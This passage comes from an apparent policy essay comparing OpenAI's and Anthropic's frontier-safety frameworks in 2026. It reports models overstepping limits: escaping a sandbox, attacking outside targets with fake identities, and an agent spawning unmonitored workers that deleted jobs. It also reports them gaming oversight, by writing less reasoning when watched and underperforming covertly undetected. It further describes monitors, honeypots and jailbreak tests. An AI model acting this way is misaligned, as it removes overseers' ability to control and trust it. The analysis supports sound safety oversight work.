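| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, tested by Irregular | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once, tested by Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The sandbox test matters most for the development threshold, because a model that can break such software is harder to contain while still in training. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on this software alone and adds other layers of security, such as virtual machines. However, all but one of the flaws in the test were previously unknown, so Astra was finding weaknesses that OpenAI could not have looked up and fixed.

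OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra real targets in a laboratory. They supervised the model but could not offer it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through a browser's defences and could run its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

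OpenAI could have argued that these results fell short of the definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described successful expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw Astra find severe flaws in software including browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main test.

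OpenAI had a commercial reason to make that argument but chose the stricter rating. This is good evidence that the threshold influenced the company, although the rating turned out to be much less burdensome than the framework's wording implied.

### The safeguards against attackers

OpenAI had to protect against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking systems without permission. It acknowledged that the second danger can arise during development as well as after release.

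OpenAI relied first on refusals to prevent misuse. In tests with jailbreaks designed to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by nearly four-fifths.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement somewhat. According to the system card, OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. However, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which suggests that the improvement extends beyond the attacks used in its training.

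An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time:

$$1 - 0.915^5 \approx 36\%.$$

OpenAI therefore combined refusals with other safeguards. It screened conversations with automated classifiers, looked for attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, and made Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considered risky. At launch, OpenAI accepted that these safeguards would sometimes block legitimate security researchers' work.

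### The safeguards against Astra itself

To test whether Astra would repeat the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a *honeypot*, a target planted to see who attacks it. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the July incident, and hid another answer in nearby systems that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra nearly always failed without cheating, solving the assigned problem legitimately only 1.3% of the time.

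That is a large improvement, and OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these. But the test used only two planted systems. OpenAI later added a note to the system card saying that a rate of zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it invented fake identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that its developers would trust it and accept malicious code. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

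Astra apparently respects stated limits much better than unstated ones. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real. This possibility is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's models had broken into real companies earlier that year while treating them as part of an exercise.

Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. At the highest level of effort, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

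#### Monitoring and its cost

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

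OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored *inference* (running a model to produce output). Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power is smaller, since many other kinds of work don't need it.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. According to Pachocki, the monitors had not been running on the model that escaped in July because OpenAI had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that monitors only the models it believes are dangerous can repeat this mistake. OpenAI's new rule is broader, but it still depends on a judgment of how capable a model is.

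### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, which works best when the model writes down what it is thinking. OpenAI found that this monitoring worked substantially less well for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, lists this among the most important facts about the launch.

Part of the problem is that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models unusual instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and measured how often they complied. For reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

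Astra also needs less written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute estimated that Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. The institute warned that Astra's result might be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems before.

OpenAI tested what this could mean in practice by ordering Astra to attack a honeypot. In some runs, it also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but could not see its actions. Nobody told Astra to hide in those runs, but it wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

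Actions reveal much less when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

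OpenAI's usual check for underperformance on tests has become much less reliable, which weakens the rest of Astra's classification. OpenAI placed Astra below Critical in biology because the model scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests for that level. It placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement after results such as solving 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research. Nobody has shown that Astra underperformed on these tests.

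OpenAI went ahead with the release mainly because it considered Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. When it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging each model's written reasoning, so some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. But Astra's results also improved on the honeypot test, which doesn't depend on reading its reasoning in this way.

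OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't give that limit.

### What stopped and what continued

The halt that the framework described would have covered all further development of Astra. OpenAI's actual pause was much narrower.

| Work | What happened |
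|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters, if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | stopped immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | paused for two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | paused from August 7, with much of it still paused on August 18 |
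| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | on hold until August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | still on hold on September 1 |
| Astra work that met the new requirements | allowed to continue |
| Smaller-scale training and tests | continuing by August 18 |
| Other research and work on products | continued |

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first so it could resume before other research. A literal halt would have stopped this work too, even though OpenAI needed to study Astra to find out whether its safeguards worked.

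### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

The favourable reading is that the framework worked. OpenAI had described a dangerous capability in advance, and when it found signs of that capability, it told the public within a day and delayed a valuable model. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. OpenAI made that choice about six months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

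The less favourable reading is based on the framework's wording. It called for a halt, but OpenAI continued some of Astra's development. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

One defence OpenAI could offer of the partial pause is that it had specified the necessary controls by August 7 and allowed only work that complied with them. A halt that lasts until a company has written down its requirements can be very short if the company writes quickly. On September 1, OpenAI also published a short account of the safeguards required for a model as capable as Astra.

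But neither document sets a standard that an outsider could use to check OpenAI's work. The September account requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" serious misuse and to detect dangerous actions "rapidly", but doesn't specify how much protection is enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected in 2025 that the company's rules on safeguards generally left out the level of assurance, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. Sixteen months later, OpenAI described far more safeguards, but his objection still applied.

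The other defence is that OpenAI did not know Astra was Critical until about September 1, and by then it considered the safeguards sufficient. On this view, the halt clause never took effect. But then any company could avoid a halt by waiting to confirm the rating until its safeguards were ready. The defence is also inconsistent with OpenAI's practice at the High level, where it treats a model as having reached the threshold if it can't rule that out. Under that practice, the halt would have had to begin on August 7.

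OpenAI describes the framework more loosely. In its August 7 announcement, it called the framework "a guide" for identifying new capabilities and planning what to do about them. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had summarised the rule as requiring sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models, without mentioning a halt. If that general rule is the real commitment, OpenAI complied as long as its safeguards were sufficient. It has published a lot of evidence on whether they were, but it made the final judgment itself.

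OpenAI's clearest failure was not updating its rules. It had nearly sixteen months to decide what it would require of a Critical model, but it worked out many of the requirements when it already had such a model and was preparing to sell it. Companies write rules in advance partly to avoid making them under that pressure.

OpenAI did not do what the halt clause plainly said, though the pause was a real sacrifice and the new controls were probably more useful than a complete halt without them would have been. Its treatment of Astra looks closer to the 2023 rule, under which a model with critical abilities could be trained and even sold if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The 2025 text had seemed stricter, but OpenAI took the more permissive approach the first time that text applied.

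### The rewriting of the framework

On August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treated this as an admission that the rules were outdated. That seems fair for the rules on development, because the framework's detailed procedure mostly covered clearing models for release, and both of OpenAI's problems that summer appeared before that stage.

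OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. On September 28, it released its early guidelines on safety cases and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, it described its reviews before research, internal deployment and external deployment. These cover more of a model's life than the 2025 text did, but they don't name a capability level at which training must stop.

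OpenAI has also become better at carrying out a halt. After a model in training reached the internet in September, staff needed about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. OpenAI then built a system called Control Room, which can stop any research task within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the software that runs a model needs clearance from Control Room before the model can respond. Control Room blocks the response if staff or a monitor has stopped the task. If Control Room itself fails, the models can't respond until it is working again. Tasks in which a model works as an agent also need an approved safety case.

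This solves a practical problem the framework had not addressed, though OpenAI still has to decide when to order a stop to training. Such an order is useful only if the company knows what is running and can stop all of it.

Around the beginning of December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry share capability thresholds for development. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from losing out to less careful ones, according to People Matters. OpenAI had not yet published a replacement for its own development thresholds.

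### GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in self-improvement. OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology but rated it below High in self-improvement.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for acknowledging the self-improvement rating when it could have avoided it. He thinks the extra monitoring and alignment checks have some value but would not be enough in the cases that matter most.

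In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had promised in September not to let monitoring decline past a limit, but it hasn't published a number, so outsiders can't tell how close the new model came to the limit.

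By then, OpenAI was selling at least three models rated Critical in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. OpenAI considers the two GPT-6.2 models its most capable releases for cybersecurity, but they have the same rating as the first Astra. A far more dangerous successor would also be rated Critical, and no further cybersecurity threshold would require OpenAI to stop.

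## Anthropic's promise to pause training, and its withdrawal

From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used the same capability threshold for training and deployment but required different safeguards for each. The company needed strong enough security before it could train or store a model above the threshold, and protections against misuse before it could deploy one. If its models became dangerous faster than it could prepare these safeguards, it would pause training.

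Anthropic withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of the policy. It now commits to delaying its work only in circumstances that depend on its competitors, and it publishes regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to know more about such models when they were closer to being built.

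Version 1 distinguished the risks of possessing a model from the risks of using it. Its rules for training and storage addressed the risks of possession, which were that someone could steal the model or that it could escape during internal use. Risks from use, including misuse by the company's own staff, fell under the rules for deployment.

| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2 (October 2024 to February 2026) |
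|---|---|---|
| Training | pause if a model reaches the next level before the security for that level is ready | do not train a model as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place; pause pretraining if a model gets there first |
| Storing weights | at ASL-3, criminals are unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense | meet the ASL-3 Security Standard or equivalent temporary measures; if neither is possible, delete the weights |
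| Deployment | at ASL-3, no release if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard or equivalent temporary measures; if neither is possible, withdraw the model |

If Anthropic had the necessary security measures ready but not the protections against misuse, it could train and keep a model but not sell it. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the same for a model rated "high", because it set a higher risk limit for development than for deployment. Anthropic's restriction would last only until the deployment safeguards were ready.

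Anthropic originally said it would pause if its progress outran "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted by PC Gamer. In version 1 it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) again described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

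Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses in following version 1 during the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. A more important lapse was that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain with the required safety buffer. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this lapse posed minimal risk at the time. But a promise to stop at a threshold does little if the company can't tell how close the threshold is, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.

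### The activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established this.

The evidence stayed unclear afterwards. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

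About a week before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Anthropic explained that the biological threat depended on large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable for this threat, but the change came days before Anthropic had to meet the standard, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted it.

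The deployment safeguards also had a large gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on some traffic from contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that about 50,000 people were involved and that the traffic was flagged as internal use. Version 2 had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use, relying on access controls and monitoring. Because the software setting that separated internal from external deployment was wrong, tens of thousands of outsiders got the lighter safeguards meant for staff.

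### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic claims some successes for the old policy. Making safeguards a condition of training and launching models pushed the company to build better classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers later drew on the idea.

Anthropic also gives three reasons why it could not go on:

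- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic could apply safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- Governments moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competition and growth.
- The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

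Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Under the collective-action argument, a pause by one developer might also do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In June, according to Quartz (2026), the company said that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the rest had stopped. It noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

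Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that a company can revise. Some early supporters of scaling policies never saw a long voluntary pause as a main aim. They hoped the policies would become a minimum standard for regulation, or the best available substitute if regulation never came.

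The impossibility of SL5 is a strong reason not to promise it. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because in 2025 Anthropic acted on a threshold it couldn't confirm had been reached. Doing the same at higher levels would be more disruptive, since the company might have to stop training for a long time on uncertain evidence. So the real objection seems to be the harm a mistaken pause would do while rivals continue. This objection is serious, but it applies only if a rival is close behind and less careful.

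### Plans for the company and recommendations for the industry

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has published two lists of safeguards, one that it plans to achieve whatever others do and one that it thinks the whole industry would need. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

| A model can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
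|---|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
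| plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it and give it wide access | report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | a strong argument that the models won't do so |
| fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up | ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and outside review | strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

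The two lists differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that a model capable of automating research is safe, but itself plans only activities that should make such a model safer.

Anthropic has changed the definition of this threshold twice. In the current text, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI contributes to a doubling of the rate of progress. A doubled rate means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring

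$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

times as much. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

In July Anthropic added that the threshold is crossed only if overall progress speeds up. If AI made research far more productive but progress from other sources slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant, the company would not count the threshold as crossed, because it could expect the trend to continue instead of accelerating. This is sensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, but a company could then hand most of its research to its models and stay below the threshold. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help suggests that the exact definition may soon matter.

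No threshold in version 3 by itself requires Anthropic to stop training. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about further training and deployment. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

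Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on. The goals are not firm commitments, but the company has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date. When it set that goal, it had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it.

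### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in the circumstances that Appendix A of the policy describes. The table adds the case that the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
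| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | no commitment to delay |

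The omission follows directly from the collective-action argument. It means that the promise to delay lapses in a situation that Anthropic considered likely enough to rewrite its policy for.

"Highly capable" means a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team develop a new pathogen, but couldn't automate AI research, would not trigger either promise to delay. The old policy also tied the pause to dangerous abilities in biology.

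Both promises also depend on strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic acknowledges it will often lack. Suppose two careful companies with equally capable models adopt this appendix. If neither can verify the other's safeguards, neither has to wait. Audits that both companies trusted would fix this without any change to the text. The arrangement gives each company a reason to prove that it is careful, which may be the best argument for it.

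If Anthropic is ahead, the delay can last only as long as its lead. Amodei estimates that this would rarely be more than a few months, after which the company could resume because a less careful rival had caught up.

Anthropic once had separate conditions for training a model and for releasing it, but it now applies a single test to both in the cases where it promises to wait.

### Internal deployment under the current policy

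Version 3.4 regulates internal deployment mainly through disclosure. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This always includes models that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic concludes after one report and before the next that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next report must also review how Anthropic decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

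Under these rules, outsiders learn more than they usually do about private models. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that a model meets the description, so the company decides when the period begins. A companion rule requires an analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post about an early version of that rule, argues that the company broke it with Mythos Preview. According to the post, Anthropic itself considered the model publicly deployed by the time it was announced on April 7. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for such updates.

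Anthropic's recommendations for insiders are stricter. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to assess its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Until July, Anthropic gave the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to give it to at least 200 employees. This change protects secrets better, but fewer people can object if the public version is misleading.

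Outside readers matter because a company can follow every step of the new process and still be wrong about the risk. In February, Anthropic concluded in its first report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which reviewed the report voluntarily and saw some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### The dispute over version 3

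Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and that this makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before acting on it. In a second essay, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because its central requirement is a "strong argument" and Anthropic can change the text at any time.

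Mowshowitz also cites Peter Wildeford, who argues that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Mowshowitz says this applies especially when Anthropic is in the lead. Anthropic describes the recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk low, so if it does less while leading, it is accepting more risk than it thinks the world should.

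Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI are more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep. They also welcome the new reports, although these still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's partial pause in August is some evidence against this, but a company can pause once and still write weaker rules.

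Anthropic responded to one complaint within weeks, correcting the impression that it had decided never to pause. In version 3.1 it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" pausing outside the listed situations. But every company is already free to pause, and a promise to pause is useful because it limits the company's freedom to continue training.

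Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that hearing the Sirens would make him want to steer towards them. The metaphor suits the old promise well, because a company most needs a rule about pausing when it has a valuable model, close competitors and good-sounding reasons to continue. But Ulysses knew what he would hear, while Anthropic had committed to safeguards that it had not yet defined and, at the highest levels, might never be able to build.

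#### Whether the promise was ever binding

Anthropic's promise to pause was explicit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise, and the company's board could change the policy. In version 1, Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2 added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So the current policy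 exaggerates how much it differs from the old one when it describes the old one as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

Version 2 required Anthropic to pause unless it invoked an exception, which it could do only once a careless competitor had appeared. Version 3 allows Anthropic to continue unless one of the listed situations applies, so uncertainty about competitors is now enough for it to go ahead.

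Anthropic changed the rule before following it became a heavy burden. It says that it met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable expense and wanted to restructure the policy before reaching higher levels. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out the next threshold for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks from misalignment, not an automatic pause. The timing therefore shows that the harder parts of the policy were starting to matter, but not that Anthropic was escaping an imminent halt.

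### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organisations instead. The model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The programme for these organisations, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair software before attackers had a similar tool. Meanwhile, Anthropic was using the model heavily for its own coding, data generation and other work.

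Defenders of separate thresholds recommend this arrangement, in which the company and vetted partners can use a model but no one else can. The policy did not require it, because none of version 3's four thresholds concerns hacking. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include. Anthropic therefore based its most prominent decision to hold back a release on its own judgment rather than on a published threshold. The decision reflects well on that judgment, but an outsider reading the policy in March could not have predicted it.

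Anthropic later began offering different levels of access to the same model, instead of either releasing or withholding it entirely. Nusca (2026) describes Fable as the wide-release version of a Claude model and Mythos as the limited-access version. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later it suspended both to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the controls, according to Willison (2026). The government, rather than Anthropic's policy, therefore determined who could use the models for almost three weeks.

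When a company offers one model in two versions, the release threshold depends on safeguards and customers as well as capability. It also gives people a reason to try to bypass the barrier between the versions. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors had found a way to obtain a key to Mythos Preview and hold unrestricted conversations with it. The company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

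### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is the clearest example of how the company now decides whether to continue developing AI. In it, Anthropic described the risks from its models, including the unreleased Model 2, and concluded that continued development passed a cost-benefit test and that a general pause was unnecessary.

Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into real systems during tests. It was also less confident about Model 2 than it had been about earlier models. Axios reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' capabilities. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but its lead on a general index of capability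 was equal to only about a month of progress.

The argument about misalignment depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, such as the ability to reason or act without leaving signs a monitor could find. Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice a problem, since the company had overlooked break-ins by its own models until OpenAI's incident prompted a search.

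For new biological weapons, Anthropic published numbers of the kind that companies have usually left out. It gave each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Its overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Those are the results for ten such groups, with every figure at the bottom or the top of its range:

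$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{20{,}000}, \qquad 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \frac{1}{50}.$$

The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, so it is hard to say how much benefit would justify the risk. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest estimate is too low and objects to several of the inputs. He can dispute them because Anthropic published them, which is better than only stating that the risk is acceptable.

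Anthropic counted as benefits the example it sets for other companies, its handling of Mythos, its alignment research and its support for some safety laws. It also acknowledged that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, as competitors copy its models, learn from its research and attract investment. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the benefits but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own existence is worth the risk. An outside reviewer could at least have checked the reasoning, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for a review.

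The report also disclosed failures in internal deployment. In one case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Anthropic discovered this because the agent accidentally deleted other people's jobs. The company's security still followed ASL-3, which isn't designed to stop the strongest state attackers, even though Model 2 was probably more valuable to steal than anything Anthropic had sold. Mowshowitz objects to this, and he seems right. Under a cost-benefit test, training can continue before security has caught up, which the old pause was supposed to prevent.

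At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was under way or already over when the August report appeared. The pause and the August report are compatible if the pause covered only part of the company's work.

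By the end of November Anthropic had also put off pretraining its next model. It had paused the general release of new advanced models too, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has announced more pauses in the nine months since it withdrew its promise than in the two and a half years when the promise was in force. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer's pauses by both companies but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic chose when each of its pauses would begin and what it would cover, and it can choose when to end them.

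## Where Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers draw the lines

Meta and OpenAI are the only large American developers that still set a higher threshold for development than for release. In April 2026, Meta changed the instruction at its development threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Google DeepMind uses the same capability thresholds for both decisions but asks for different safeguards for each, much as Anthropic did until February 2026. Microsoft has a fairly clear rule for release, but its promise to pause development isn't tied to any threshold.

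### Google DeepMind

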